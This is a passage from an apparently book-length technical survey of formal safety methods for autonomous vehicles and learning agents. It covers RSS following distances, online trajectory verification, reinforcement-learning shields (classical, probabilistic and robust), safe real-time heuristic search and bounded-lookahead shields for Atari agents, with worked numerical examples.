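Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car may travel up to 65.4 metres before it stops, and the front car will travel at least 25 metres, so the rear car must stay at least 40.4 metres behind.

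When the distance falls below d_min, the rear car must make a *proper response*. For up to ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that it must brake by at least b_min until the distance is safe again, and if it stops before then, it must stay stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always responds properly never hits the car in front. When there are several other cars, the car works out its proper response to each one separately and follows the strictest, which keeps the amount of computation small.

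The proof holds only if the front car brakes no harder than b_max. If it brakes at 10 m/s², it stops within 20 metres. The rear car then has five metres less space than it needs, so the two collide even though the rear car has followed every rule.

More generally, no car can exclude every crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has vehicles on all sides, and if they all steer towards it, it cannot avoid a collision. A rule against getting into such a position would prevent it from driving at all. RSS therefore defines who is to blame. If the distance has become unsafe and one car fails to respond properly, that car is responsible for the accident. The idea comes from the legal duty of care, under which drivers must take reasonable precautions but may make reasonable assumptions about others. RSS expresses these assumptions as numbers, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators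 to set.

Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), there would be no accidents if every driver followed the rules and kept within the assumptions. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the original rules used equations but were not stated in a formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences mechanically. It uses a logic of obligation and permission to make this possible. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS more as a way of breaking safety down into conditions that a program can check than as a method of driving. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) brings the rules back to dL. It proves safety for a general controller that leaves many choices open, then narrows it to specific controllers that inherit the proof, and uses ModelPlex to compare them with observed behaviour.

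### Verification during the drive

A formula for one lane does not cover a junction where a van hides the crossing and a cyclist may turn left or go straight. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff argue that no two traffic situations are the same and that engineers could not verify them all beforehand, even by grouping them. Their framework verifies each planned trajectory just before the car drives it.

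Althoff and Dolan (2014) had already tried this on a real vehicle, in test drives at Carnegie Mellon. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, they computed the area the automated car might occupy at each moment, given its disturbances and measurement errors, and the area other road users might occupy. If the two never overlap, the plan is safe with respect to the uncertainties in the model.

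Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, aim for what they call *legal safety*. The vehicle must never cause an accident, whatever the others do within the traffic rules. The verifier works alongside an ordinary motion planner, which needs no proof of its own:

1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory.
2. The verifier predicts every place that each road user could lawfully reach, moment by moment.
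3. It checks that the next stretch of the intended trajectory avoids all these places, and looks for a *fail-safe trajectory* that leads from the end of that stretch to a safe state, such as a standstill in a permitted spot.
4. If it finds one, the car drives the stretch and the cycle repeats. Otherwise the car follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous round.

The car therefore always has a verified trajectory to fall back on, and this property holds from round to round, like a loop invariant. The guarantee also holds when verification is slow. A planner that proposes twenty trajectories a second leaves the verifier 50 milliseconds for each, and a difficult junction may take longer. The car then follows the trajectory it has already verified, which may cause an unnecessary stop.

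The short stretches are necessary because the predicted areas grow quickly. A car ahead travelling at 10 metres per second may brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 1 m/s². After one second, its possible positions cover 4.5 metres of road. After three seconds, they cover 28 metres. A verifier that required ten-second plans to be safe throughout would reject almost all of them.

Pek and colleagues tested the method on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even when they paired the verifier with a planner that ignored all other road users, leaving the verifier alone to prevent every collision. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a press release from the Technical University of Munich, Althoff says that in the simulations the verifier did not impair the driving and brought the vehicle to a safe stop in emergencies.

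Testing the verifier with a planner that ignored traffic was a hard test, and the result is strong evidence that the verifier works. Pek and colleagues also suggest that the method could drastically reduce the number of accidents, which is harder to conclude from simulated cases. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had warned that a simulator that predicts accidents well for one way of driving may fail for another, because people react to unusual manoeuvres in ways the simulator does not model. If the recorded vehicles only repeat their original movements, they cannot react, even when an automated car stops where a human would have driven on.

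TUM's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification* describes a joint research project with Ford to develop online verification. The work is still some way from use in ordinary cars.

### Missed objects, rule-breakers and needless stops

The most serious objection concerns perception. Online verification can allow for a cyclist whose position is uncertain by half a metre by enlarging the area she may occupy, but if the sensors miss her altogether, it has no area to enlarge.

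Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that a car should detect every object with at least two independent systems, such as cameras and radar. If each system misses a dangerous object about once in 32,000 hours, both miss it together about once in a billion hours. Engineers could check the individual rates with roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. This calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, but heavy snow can impair several sensors at once, and the combined rate may then be much higher.

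Legal safety assumes that other road users obey the law, so a car verified as legally safe can still hit a pedestrian who crosses on red. RSS adds a rule that a car must avoid any accident it can avoid without causing another, but no theorem guarantees that it will succeed. A verifier could also stop assuming lawful behaviour from someone it has already observed breaking a rule, though this would not help with the first offence.

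Widening the assumptions for everybody makes the car more cautious. In the example with two cars at 20 metres per second, if the rear car allows for the front car stopping instantly, the safe distance rises from 40.4 to 65.4 metres. With cars five metres long, one lane would then carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590, and human drivers would keep cutting into the gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues openly accept this trade-off, which is why they want society to choose the numbers rather than each manufacturer.

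Better proofs can remove excess caution that comes only from crude mathematics. The first version of the robot's test assumed full acceleration, whatever acceleration the robot chose. Mitsch and colleagues replaced this with the chosen acceleration, following work on cruise control that Loos and others published in 2013. They also describe a robot driving at 4 metres per second round a circle with a circumference of 2 metres. With a one-second cycle, the original test reserved 4 metres for the robot's movement, although it never gets more than about 0.64 metres from where it started. A revised test measures the obstacle's distance from the circle instead.

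Mitsch and colleagues also proved that a safe robot can make progress. On a straight path without obstacles, it reaches a target area by a deadline that they calculate from its speed, acceleration and braking. For a cart that starts at rest 20 metres away, approaches at one metre per second and decides every 0.4 seconds, any deadline over 22.4 seconds is enough, provided the target area is more than 0.9 metres long. At a crossing, they also assume that the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed, because a vehicle that parks in the middle can hold up a safe robot forever.

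## Filtering actions against temporal rules: shields, from 2015

The proofs about braking enforce one kind of rule, that a vehicle keeps its distance. Other rules concern the order of events or how long something lasts. For example, a valve that has just opened may have to stay open for three seconds, to limit wear. Computer scientists usually write such rules in *linear temporal logic*, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. The formula for bounded safety used a limited form of its "always" operator, here written G. Another operator, X, means "at the next step". With one step per second, the valve rule is

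G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open)).

In words, whenever the valve is closed now and open one second from now, it must also be open two and three seconds from now.

### From whole controllers to shields

In *reactive synthesis*, a computer uses these formulas to build a complete controller that obeys them whatever the environment does. In 1989, Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved that this can take doubly exponential time. A formula with n parts can create about 2ⁿ combinations of pending obligations. The controller has to act before the future is known, so it may have to track sets of these combinations, of which there are 2^(2ⁿ). For n = 5 that number is about four billion, and for n = 10 it has 309 digits.

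Restricted classes of rules made synthesis more practical. One class, GR(1), covers requirements of the form "if the environment keeps meeting certain conditions, the agent keeps meeting its own". In 2006, Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar showed that synthesis time for such rules grows only roughly as the cube of the number of states. But the number of states can still double with each new feature, and somebody must still describe the environment accurately enough for the controller to do its whole job.

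In 2015, Roderick Bloem and his colleagues proposed synthesising only a shield, which intervenes when an action chosen by another program would break a safety rule. Synthesis therefore requires just the safety rules and a coarse model of whatever is relevant to them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. These agents need protection most while they are learning, because they try actions whose consequences they haven't yet learned.

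### The safety game

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open inflow valve lets in between one and two litres a second. Up to one litre a second flows out, whether the valve is open or closed. The level must stay between 1 and 99 litres, and the valve must keep each new setting for three seconds. The agent operates the valve and tries to save energy. It has to discover how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, but the shield doesn't need that information.

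The level rule applies to single states, but the valve rule applies to a stretch of time. A computer can turn the valve rule into a rule about single states by adding a counter to the state, here the number of seconds the valve must still keep its setting. Standard methods derive such counters from the formula automatically. Breaking either rule then means reaching a failure state.

The shield then comes from a *safety game* between the agent, which sets the valve, and the environment, which chooses the flows:

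1. Start with the set of all states that obey the rules.
2. Delete every state from which no available action keeps all possible successors inside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round deletes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, allow exactly those actions whose possible successors all lie in the set.

If the level is measured in whole litres, the tank has 99 permitted levels, two valve settings and three counter values, which combine to give 594 states. Each second, the level rises by up to two litres if the valve is open and falls by up to one litre if it is closed.

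The first round deletes six states. In one of them, the tank holds 98 litres and the valve must stay open for another second, so the level could reach 100. The second round deletes three more. In one of these, the tank holds 96 litres and the valve must stay open for another two seconds, so after one second the system could be in the deleted state described above. The third round deletes nothing.

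| Valve | Seconds it must keep its setting | Levels that remain |
|---|---|---|
| open | 2 | 1 to 95 |
| open | 1 | 1 to 97 |
| open | 0 | 1 to 99 |
| closed | 2 | 3 to 99 |
| closed | 1 | 2 to 99 |
| closed | 0 | 1 to 99 |

Opening the valve lets in up to two litres during the first second, and the valve must then stay open for two more seconds. According to the table, the level after that first second may be at most 95, so the agent may open the valve only at 93 litres or less. By the same reasoning, it may close the valve only at 4 litres or more. At 1 litre the shield forces a closed valve open, and at 98 or 99 litres it forces an open valve shut. Alshiekh and colleagues obtained the same limits of 93 and 4 from a slightly larger game with 602 states.

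The remaining states form a safe set, so the guarantee has no time horizon. The method is essentially the backward calculation of Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, applied to a finite model with the environment as the disturbance. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that its running time is only proportional to the size of the graph of states and transitions. They report that the best methods can handle billions of states, though real applications may need far more. (Later shields check only a limited number of steps ahead, or use a world model learned from data.)

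Like the earlier guarantees, this one depends on the model. Any departure from the model counts as a win for the agent in the game, so if a burst pipe drains five litres a second, the tank can run dry without contradicting the proof.

The limits also assume that the sensor reading is current. If the reading is one second old and the valve is open, the level may already be two litres higher, so the shield must close the valve at a reading of 96 instead of 98. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) extends classical shields to delayed observations and tests them in a driving simulator.

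### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of the safe actions to choose from. A *post-shield* replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

Pre-shields work with learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several popular algorithms do. Post-shields work with almost any agent, including one with a finished policy that cannot be retrained. But Könighofer and colleagues warn that a carelessly implemented post-shield can slow learning, because it limits exploration and may credit the reward to the wrong action.

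Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to assign reward when the shield replaces an unsafe action. The learner can assign a penalty to the action it proposed, which discourages it from proposing that action again. Or it can assign the proposed action the reward that the replacement earned, in which case it may keep proposing unsafe actions forever. Neither method ensures that the trained policy is safe by itself, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

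The agent can also submit a ranking of several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe one, and the agent can learn from the rejected ones at the same time.

Both kinds of shield are proven to have two properties. *Correctness* means that no breach ever occurs in a world that fits the model, and that the agent always has at least one permitted action. *Minimal interference* means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some world that fits both the model and everything observed so far, taking it would create a risk of a breach whatever the agent did afterwards.

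The safety game covers every available action, so solving it gives the largest safe set the model permits. This is an advantage over Simplex, whose recoverable region depends on one particular backup controller. A coarse model still leads to unnecessary blocking, because the shield must allow for possibilities that a more precise model would rule out.

### Effects on learning

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four settings and found that they mostly helped the learner rather than holding it back. Solving the game took at most two seconds in the settings for which they report a time.

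In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall. It also had to avoid a moving opponent in one world and not linger on bombs in the other. Only the unshielded learners had episodes with negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. In the world with the opponent, only the learner that ranked three actions and received no penalty for rejected ones found the best route. A simulated car that learned to drive round a block never crashed with a shield, but without one it was still crashing at the end of training. In the water tank, shielded learners found policies as good as those of unshielded learners in much less time.

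The fourth setting was the Atari game Seaquest, in which the player steers a submarine. The shield enforced two rules: surface before the oxygen runs out, and don't surface with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers. The learner kept both rules and scored about the same as before.

The faster learning is not very surprising, since the shield contains knowledge that the unshielded learner has to acquire by crashing. In Seaquest, the learner had only the screen images, while the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. A robot's shield would have to get such information from its sensors.

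Shields also provably do not prevent learning. The proof models the world as a *Markov decision process*, in which the current state and the chosen action fix the probabilities of the next state. Adding a shield to a Markov decision process produces another Markov decision process, so any algorithm that is certain to find the best policy in such models will find the best shielded policy. The proof requires that the learner can read the shield's counters, where these matter, and that the shield's method of replacing actions does not change over time.

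### Allowing a little risk

In the safety game, the environment can make any possible move, however improbable. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone in a gusty wind. The game allows a gust at every step, so even a cell some distance from a building can count as dangerous. Rare sensor and motor failures cause the same difficulty. A model that omits them understates the risk, but a model that allows them at any moment may leave no safe action.

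In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured how restrictive classical shields can be. In one test, where an agent crosses a slippery corridor beside a pit, a classical shield allowed only 2% of the agent's choices.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare the risks of different actions. The risk of an action is the probability of a later failure if the agent takes this action now and behaves as safely as possible from then on. The *δ-shield*, with δ (delta) between 0 and 1, allows an action if

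δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk of any available action).

With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has a permitted action. But if the lowest risk is zero, only actions with zero risk pass for any positive δ, and the shield is as strict as a classical one.

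Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They first observed the ghosts in small mazes to estimate how likely each move was. They left the dots out of the model because dots affect the score but not the danger, which reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The shield used a ten-step lookahead, and the largest maze took about six hours to compute on one processor core.

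These are the averages over 300 training games:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without | Games won with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

In a second test, a forklift in a warehouse had to avoid other forklifts. It completed 16% of its runs without a shield and 71% with a shield active at the eight crossings nearest the exit, the most crowded area.

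The gains are large, but the shielded player still lost most games against two or more ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step shield cannot keep the ghosts from encircling the player. By the time the danger is within ten steps, every available action may be risky, and the shield can only select the least risky one.

### Why δ-shields give no overall guarantee

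A hospital would want a guarantee about the whole trip, such as "the probability of a collision is at most 20%". Heck and colleagues show that a δ-shield cannot provide this, using a small model that is easy to restate in terms of the medicine cart.

Suppose the cart must pass three blind doorways. At each of the first two, it can stop and look, which carries no risk, or drive straight through, with a 10% risk of hitting somebody. At the third, it has no room to stop, so the 10% risk is unavoidable. A collision ends the trip. (A real cart's risks would have to be far smaller.)

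| First doorway | Second doorway | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| stop | stop | 10% |
| stop | drive through | 19% |
| drive through | stop | 19% |
| drive through | drive through | 27.1% |

The limit of 20% therefore permits the cart to drive through one of the first two doorways, but not both.

The cart now has a δ-shield with δ = 0.5. At the first doorway, driving through has a risk of 19%, assuming the cart will stop at the second, and the lowest available risk is 10%. Half of 19% is less than 10%, so the shield allows driving through. The two risks are the same at the second doorway, so the shield allows driving through there too. A cart that drives through both doorways has a total risk of 27.1%.

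Changing δ doesn't help. Any value up to about 0.526 allows the cart to drive through both doorways, and any higher value forces it to stop at both. The right action at the second doorway depends on what the cart did at the first, but a δ-shield's decisions do not depend on the past.

A shield with a memory can handle the doorways, but Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not always enough. Suppose a faulty lift takes the cart to the first or second floor with equal probability. Each floor has a safe corridor and a shortcut where the cart is certain to hit somebody, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut on only one of the floors meets the limit, whichever floor it is, but a policy that takes it on both is certain to cause a collision.

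The cart visits only one floor per trip, so when it proposes the shortcut on the first floor, the shield has no way to determine what the cart would have done on the second. If the shield blocks the shortcut, it interferes with a safe policy. If it allows the shortcut, it must always block the one on the second floor, which interferes with the other safe policy. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 100%, there is a model with only five states in which every shield that uses the history and the proposed action to guarantee the limit interferes with some safe policy.

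When the limit is zero, classical shields do both. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues had already remarked in the published version of their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), that there is no notion of a maximally permissive policy for probabilistic guarantees, and the theorem explains why.

### Shields that keep a tally

Heck and colleagues offer several shields that give up part of what the theorem rules out. The *optimistic shield* starts from the lowest possible total risk and adds the extra risk the agent takes at each step, multiplied by the probability of having reached that point.

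In the doorway example, the lowest total is 10% and the limit is 20%, so the agent can add at most ten percentage points. Driving through the first doorway adds nine. Driving through the second as well would add another 8.1 (0.9 × 9), which is more than the one point remaining, so the shield makes the cart stop. If the cart stopped at the first doorway, it may drive through the second.

This shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it can allow an unsafe one. With the lift, each shortcut adds 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, exactly the allowance, so the shield allows the shortcut on whichever floor the cart reaches, and a collision is certain.

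The *pessimistic shield* starts from the highest possible total and requires the agent to bring it down. In the doorway example, the cart must remove 7.1 points from 27.1%. Stopping at the first doorway removes 8.1 points, so the cart may drive through the second. But the shield does not let it drive through the first, even though it could then stop at the second and stay within the limit. The pessimistic shield guarantees that the agent stays within the limit, but in tests it was about as restrictive as a classical shield.

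A third kind of shield, called *saturated*, guarantees the limit and could not allow any further policy without breaking it. In the lift example, one saturated shield allows the shortcut only on the first floor, and another allows it only on the second. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no algorithm that computes one directly.

Instead, they approach one gradually. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. Then they go through a log of the agent's past choices, each with the history that led to it, and allow a choice if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The order matters because allowing an unimportant choice early in the log can leave too little of the permitted risk for a more useful one later.

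The shield can also grow while the agent is working, but only between trips. In the lift example, suppose the shield could change during a trip. On a trip to the first floor, the first shortcut would fit within the limit, so the shield would allow it. The same would happen with the second shortcut on a trip to the second floor. The cart would then take a shortcut whichever floor it went to.

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four problems. One was a drone delivery task with a limit of 20%, in which the agent flying the drone optimized only for reward. They used a variant of the δ-shield based on differences between risks, because the lowest risk was zero in all four problems.

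| Shield | Probability of failure | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 24.0% | all |
| classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield, by difference | 24.0% | all |
| built from a log | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| built between trips | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| built from a log, ignores history | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The two shields that use the history stayed within the limit and were far less restrictive than the classical shield. The δ-shield often behaved like no shield, as it did here, or like a classical shield. In a power-management problem, it let through a policy that failed 47.9% of the time, even when the limit was 1%.

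The new shields were hardly more permissive than the classical shield when the drone chose its actions at random, probably because a random agent seldom repeats a history that the shield has already approved.

They are also slower than a table, because each decision requires solving a small optimisation problem. The slowest averaged about 700 decisions a second, which would be fast enough for most robots, but an average does not establish a worst-case execution time. The shield that grows between trips becomes slower as trips get longer, so an engineer would have to limit trip length before claiming it meets a hard deadline.

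### Probabilities known only within limits

These calculations all need exact probabilities, but an engineer usually has only estimates from a limited number of observations. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) allows each probability to lie anywhere within an interval. The shield must keep the agent within its limit even with the worst values in those intervals.

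The shield carries a *violation budget* y, the probability of failure that the agent may still incur. Before each action, the agent divides the budget among the possible next states. If state s′ receives the budget v(s′), the action is permitted only if

worst-case average of v(s′) ≤ y.

A failure state needs a budget of 1, and every other state needs at least its own lowest achievable risk. In the doorway example, the budget starts at 0.2. If the cart drives through the first doorway, the condition is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.2, where v is the budget for the rest of the trip, so v can be at most about 0.111. That is enough for the unavoidable 10% risk at the third doorway, but not for the 19% needed if the cart also drives through the second.

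Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield permits stays within the limit. Under some further conditions, the best of these policies also earns almost as much reward as the best safe policy. This is consistent with the theorem about the lift because the two shields receive different information. With Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield, the agent must declare its budgets before it knows where the lift will stop. It can assign 1 to either the first or the second floor and 0 to the other, but it cannot assign 1 to both.

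Uncertainty about the risk makes the shield more restrictive. Suppose the risk at each blind doorway is the same but could be anything from 8% to 12%. In the worst case, driving through one doorway without stopping and then passing the third has a total risk of 22.6%, so the cart must stop at both of the first two. The shield can let the cart drive through one of them without stopping only if the upper end of the interval falls to about 10.6%. If the observed rate is 10%, narrowing the interval that far takes roughly 11,000 observed passages at 95% confidence.

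Observations also cannot prove that something never happens. If nobody stepped out of a side room in a thousand trips, somebody still might on the next. The method therefore requires either a list of all possible transitions or a minimum probability for each. With a minimum of 1%, an engineer who tries an action 299 times can be 95% confident of having seen any given outcome at least once. Rarer events require more trials, and the proof does not cover events less likely than the assumed minimum.

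In tests on a media-streaming problem, a grid world with bombs and a version of Pac-Man, the robust shields met the required safety level. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often missed it with few or a moderate number of samples. With very few samples, the robust method sometimes could not build a shield at all, which is better than building one with a false guarantee. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, too few to confirm a small probability of failure, so the proof is stronger evidence than the measured safety rates.

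The researchers collected the samples in a simulator, where they could try every action in every state. On a real robot, some of those actions are ones the shield is supposed to prevent. The intervals would then have to come from past records or a simulator, and the guarantee would depend on how well these match the real robot.

### How small risks add up

As the cart's two-second checks showed, a small risk in each window of time can add up to a large one. If the windows are independent and each has a 0.1% probability of failure, the same calculation gives:

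| Windows | Probability of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

If a window lasts ten seconds, a thousand of them take less than three hours. Keeping the total risk over those thousand windows to 0.1% requires a risk of about one in a million per window. Confirming this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three million windows without a failure.

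Independence is an assumption, because a guarantee for single windows doesn't establish how failures in different windows are related. If one hidden fault causes all the failures, the same robots may fail in every window, and the total risk could be as low as 0.1%. If each failure strikes a different robot, the risks add up, and the total over a thousand windows could reach 100%.

One remedy is to set a single limit for the whole mission and have the shield use it up gradually, as with the violation budget. Könighofer and colleagues suggest choosing a horizon that matches the mission time, the battery life or the duration of a safety procedure. Over unlimited time, a risk that stays above some fixed positive level leads to failure with probability one, so a limit would again exclude almost everything that a classical shield excludes. Longer horizons also require more computation and a more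 accurate model. Jansen and colleagues stopped at ten steps partly because errors in their model of the ghosts would have accumulated over a longer period.

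## Checking a limited number of steps ahead, from 2018

The water tank's shield covered all 594 states before the agent opened a valve. An Atari console's 128 bytes of memory can hold 2¹⁰²⁴ different combinations, far too many to work through. Other agents learn their destination or surroundings only once they are moving. Such agents can still search a few steps ahead before each action. The guarantees this search can give depend largely on the state in which it stops.

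### Searching for the goal and for safety

In *real-time heuristic search*, an agent has a fixed amount of time for each decision. It uses a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to explore the most promising states first. When the time is up, it moves towards the best state it has found and searches again from there. A standard method, LSS-LRTA*, also corrects these estimates along the way so that the agent does not loop forever. If there are finitely many states and each has a route to the goal, the agent eventually reaches it.

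Many domains have *dead ends*, which are states with no route to the goal. Examples are a crash and a state in which a car is going too fast to stop before a wall. In *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018) tested LSS-LRTA* in two simulated domains with dead ends. In the traffic domain, the agent crosses a 50-by-50 grid among moving obstacles, which bounce off a few protected cells called bunkers. In the racetrack domain, a car can change its speed in each direction by at most one cell per step. The racetrack heuristic is dangerous because it favours states close to the finish, which the car tends to reach at high speed. LSS-LRTA* kept running into dead ends in both domains, even when it had time to examine 1,000 states per action.

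Cserna and colleagues therefore ask the user to mark some states as safe, such as sitting in a bunker or standing still. The agent then prefers actions that leave it with a known route to a marked state. One version, simple safe search, first examines everything within k steps. This protects the agent if a marked state is always that close, but it limits the agent's speed. After the car's first step, only k − 1 steps remain for braking, so the car never goes faster than k − 1 cells per step. The experiments used k = 10, so the limit was nine cells per step.

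Their better method, SafeRTS, looks for safety only where the agent wants to go:

1. It explores up to ten states, the most promising first.
2. It picks the most promising state at the edge of the explored area and searches from there for a marked state, again examining up to ten. A second heuristic guides this search by estimating the distance to safety. For the car, this is the number of steps it needs to brake to a halt.
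3. If the search succeeds, SafeRTS stores the route. Otherwise it doubles the allowance for the next round, so that it doesn't give up too early on a long proof or spend all its time on an impossible one.
4. When the time for the decision is up, the agent heads for the most promising edge state, but only as far as the last state on the way that has a known route to safety. If there is none, the agent stays where it is, provided it can.

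Cserna and colleagues prove that a variant of SafeRTS stays safe and eventually reaches the goal. They assume the agent can observe the whole state, each action has one possible outcome, and there are finitely many states. The start and the goal must be safe, the goal must be reachable from every safe state, and the agent must be able to stay put in every safe state. The proof also requires technical conditions on the heuristic and the costs. Of these assumptions, being able to stay put matters most for timing, because an agent that can wait safely has as long as it needs to find its next move.

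SafeRTS never failed in the experiments when it committed to several actions at a time, even in the traffic domain, where the proof doesn't apply because the agent may start outside a bunker. In that domain, it was also almost as quick as a planner that could work out the whole route beforehand and whose planning time wasn't counted.

The proof covers a variant that goes to the marked state it explored most recently, but the reported results come from the rule in step 4, which performed slightly better. Cserna and colleagues also measured time by the number of states examined. This gives a bound on response time in seconds only if examining one state has a known worst-case execution time.

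They also prove that no algorithm can keep an agent safe in every domain. Suppose the hospital cart comes to a fork where the doors lock behind it. One branch leads to the ward and the other to a dead end, but the cart can't search far enough ahead to tell them apart. It has to guess, and for any rule it uses, there is a hospital in which it picks the dead end.

Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019), in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, show that a planner uses its search time more efficiently if it finishes exploring before attempting any safety proofs. A proof that starts at the edge of the explored area is shorter than one that starts further back and passes through the same edge state, and it proves the same earlier states safe.

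In the Airspace test domain, an aircraft flies faster the higher it goes but is more likely to hit an obstacle. At altitude 3, 95% of states had a route back to the safe lowest levels, and a successful proof required examining four states on average. At altitude 19, only 6% did, and a successful proof required examining 68 on average. The new planner flew faster than SafeRTS, and it did better still when it spent only a tenth of its time exploring and the rest on proofs. On one racetrack, however, the original SafeRTS often reached the goal sooner.

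### The bounded-prescience shield

SafeRTS requires someone to mark the safe states. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe et al., 2021) avoids this requirement by using the games' emulator, the program that imitates the console. A shield can save the current state of the game, try out some actions and then return to the saved state. The emulator therefore serves as an exact world model, even though its rules are not available as formulas.

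Before building the shield, the researchers checked how safely existing agents played. They wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games, such as not losing a life, not overheating the gun in Assault and not missing all the pins in Bowling. For each property, they ran seven trained agents from 30 starting states. An agent satisfied a property only if it never violated it in any of the 30 runs.

Twenty-four of the properties were violated by all seven agents, and only four were satisfied by every agent. Of the 301 combinations of agent and property, 72 passed. Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, but some of the rules that every agent broke were simple. For example, no agent reliably kept the gun in Assault from overheating, although this only required the agent to stop firing in time. Giacobbe and colleagues suggest that training for a high average reward is a poor way to obtain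 a worst-case guarantee.

Their *bounded-prescience shield* looks H steps ahead before each action. To define what it guarantees, they use paths. A path from state s₀ is a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, … of states and actions in which every transition is possible. It is safe if all its states obey the property. Let R(s₀) be the set of paths from s₀ with length H, or less if the game ends first. A policy π is *bounded safe* with bound H if, for every state s₀,

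(some safe path in R(s₀) has a₀ = π(s₀)) or (no path in R(s₀) is safe).

In other words, the policy must choose an action that begins a safe path whenever there is one.

The shield first simulates the agent's own policy. If this leads to a violation, the shield backtracks and tries other paths, then executes the agent's most preferred action that begins a safe path. The search is usually quick, but the agent has 18 possible actions, so with H = 5 the shield may have to check up to 18⁵ paths, or about 1.9 million. The emulator pauses during the search, but a robot in a real corridor could not pause its surroundings. If it made a decision every tenth of a second, it would have to be able to check about 19 million paths a second.

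The definition has two weak points. The first is that it requires only one safe path. This is sound if the world is deterministic, because the agent can follow that path. But the software that runs the games can add randomness, for example by repeating the previous action with a probability of 25% in each frame. An action could then satisfy the definition because of one lucky outcome, even if all its other outcomes are fatal. A sound definition would require a safe response to every outcome, as the water tank's safety game does. In their tests, Giacobbe and colleagues varied only how long the agent stayed idle at the start, and everything after that was deterministic.

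The paper's introduction describes a different rule, under which the shield accepts an action only if every path that follows it is safe. This would cover chance outcomes, but it would also block an action merely because the agent could choose an unsafe one later. A cart near a wall could hardly move, since one of its paths always leads into the wall.

The other weak point is that any action satisfies the definition when no safe path exists, so the shield then allows any action. A policy can therefore be bounded safe in this sense and still cause a failure within H steps. The formula in Goodall and Belardinelli's later work rules this out.

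With H = 5, the shield made both tested agents satisfy all the *shallow* properties, those whose violation an agent can still avoid by acting differently at most ten frames beforehand. It needed no retraining, which is useful for agents that had broken even simple rules. But one agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and the other violated 21, with or without the shield. In Bowling, the agent throws the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins. Looking even ten steps ahead would mean checking up to 3.6 trillion paths.

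### When the check comes too late

A vehicle is moving towards a wall at 10 m/s and can either drive on or brake. It brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 10 metres to stop. A shield checks half a second ahead, in five steps of 0.1 seconds.

The shield lets the vehicle drive on for one step if it could then avoid the wall by braking for the other four. The vehicle would cover 1 metre in the first step and 3.6 metres in the rest, so the shield first intervenes when the wall is about 4.6 metres away. But the vehicle needs 10 metres to stop, so if it brakes from 4.6 metres, it still hits the wall at about 7.3 metres per second.

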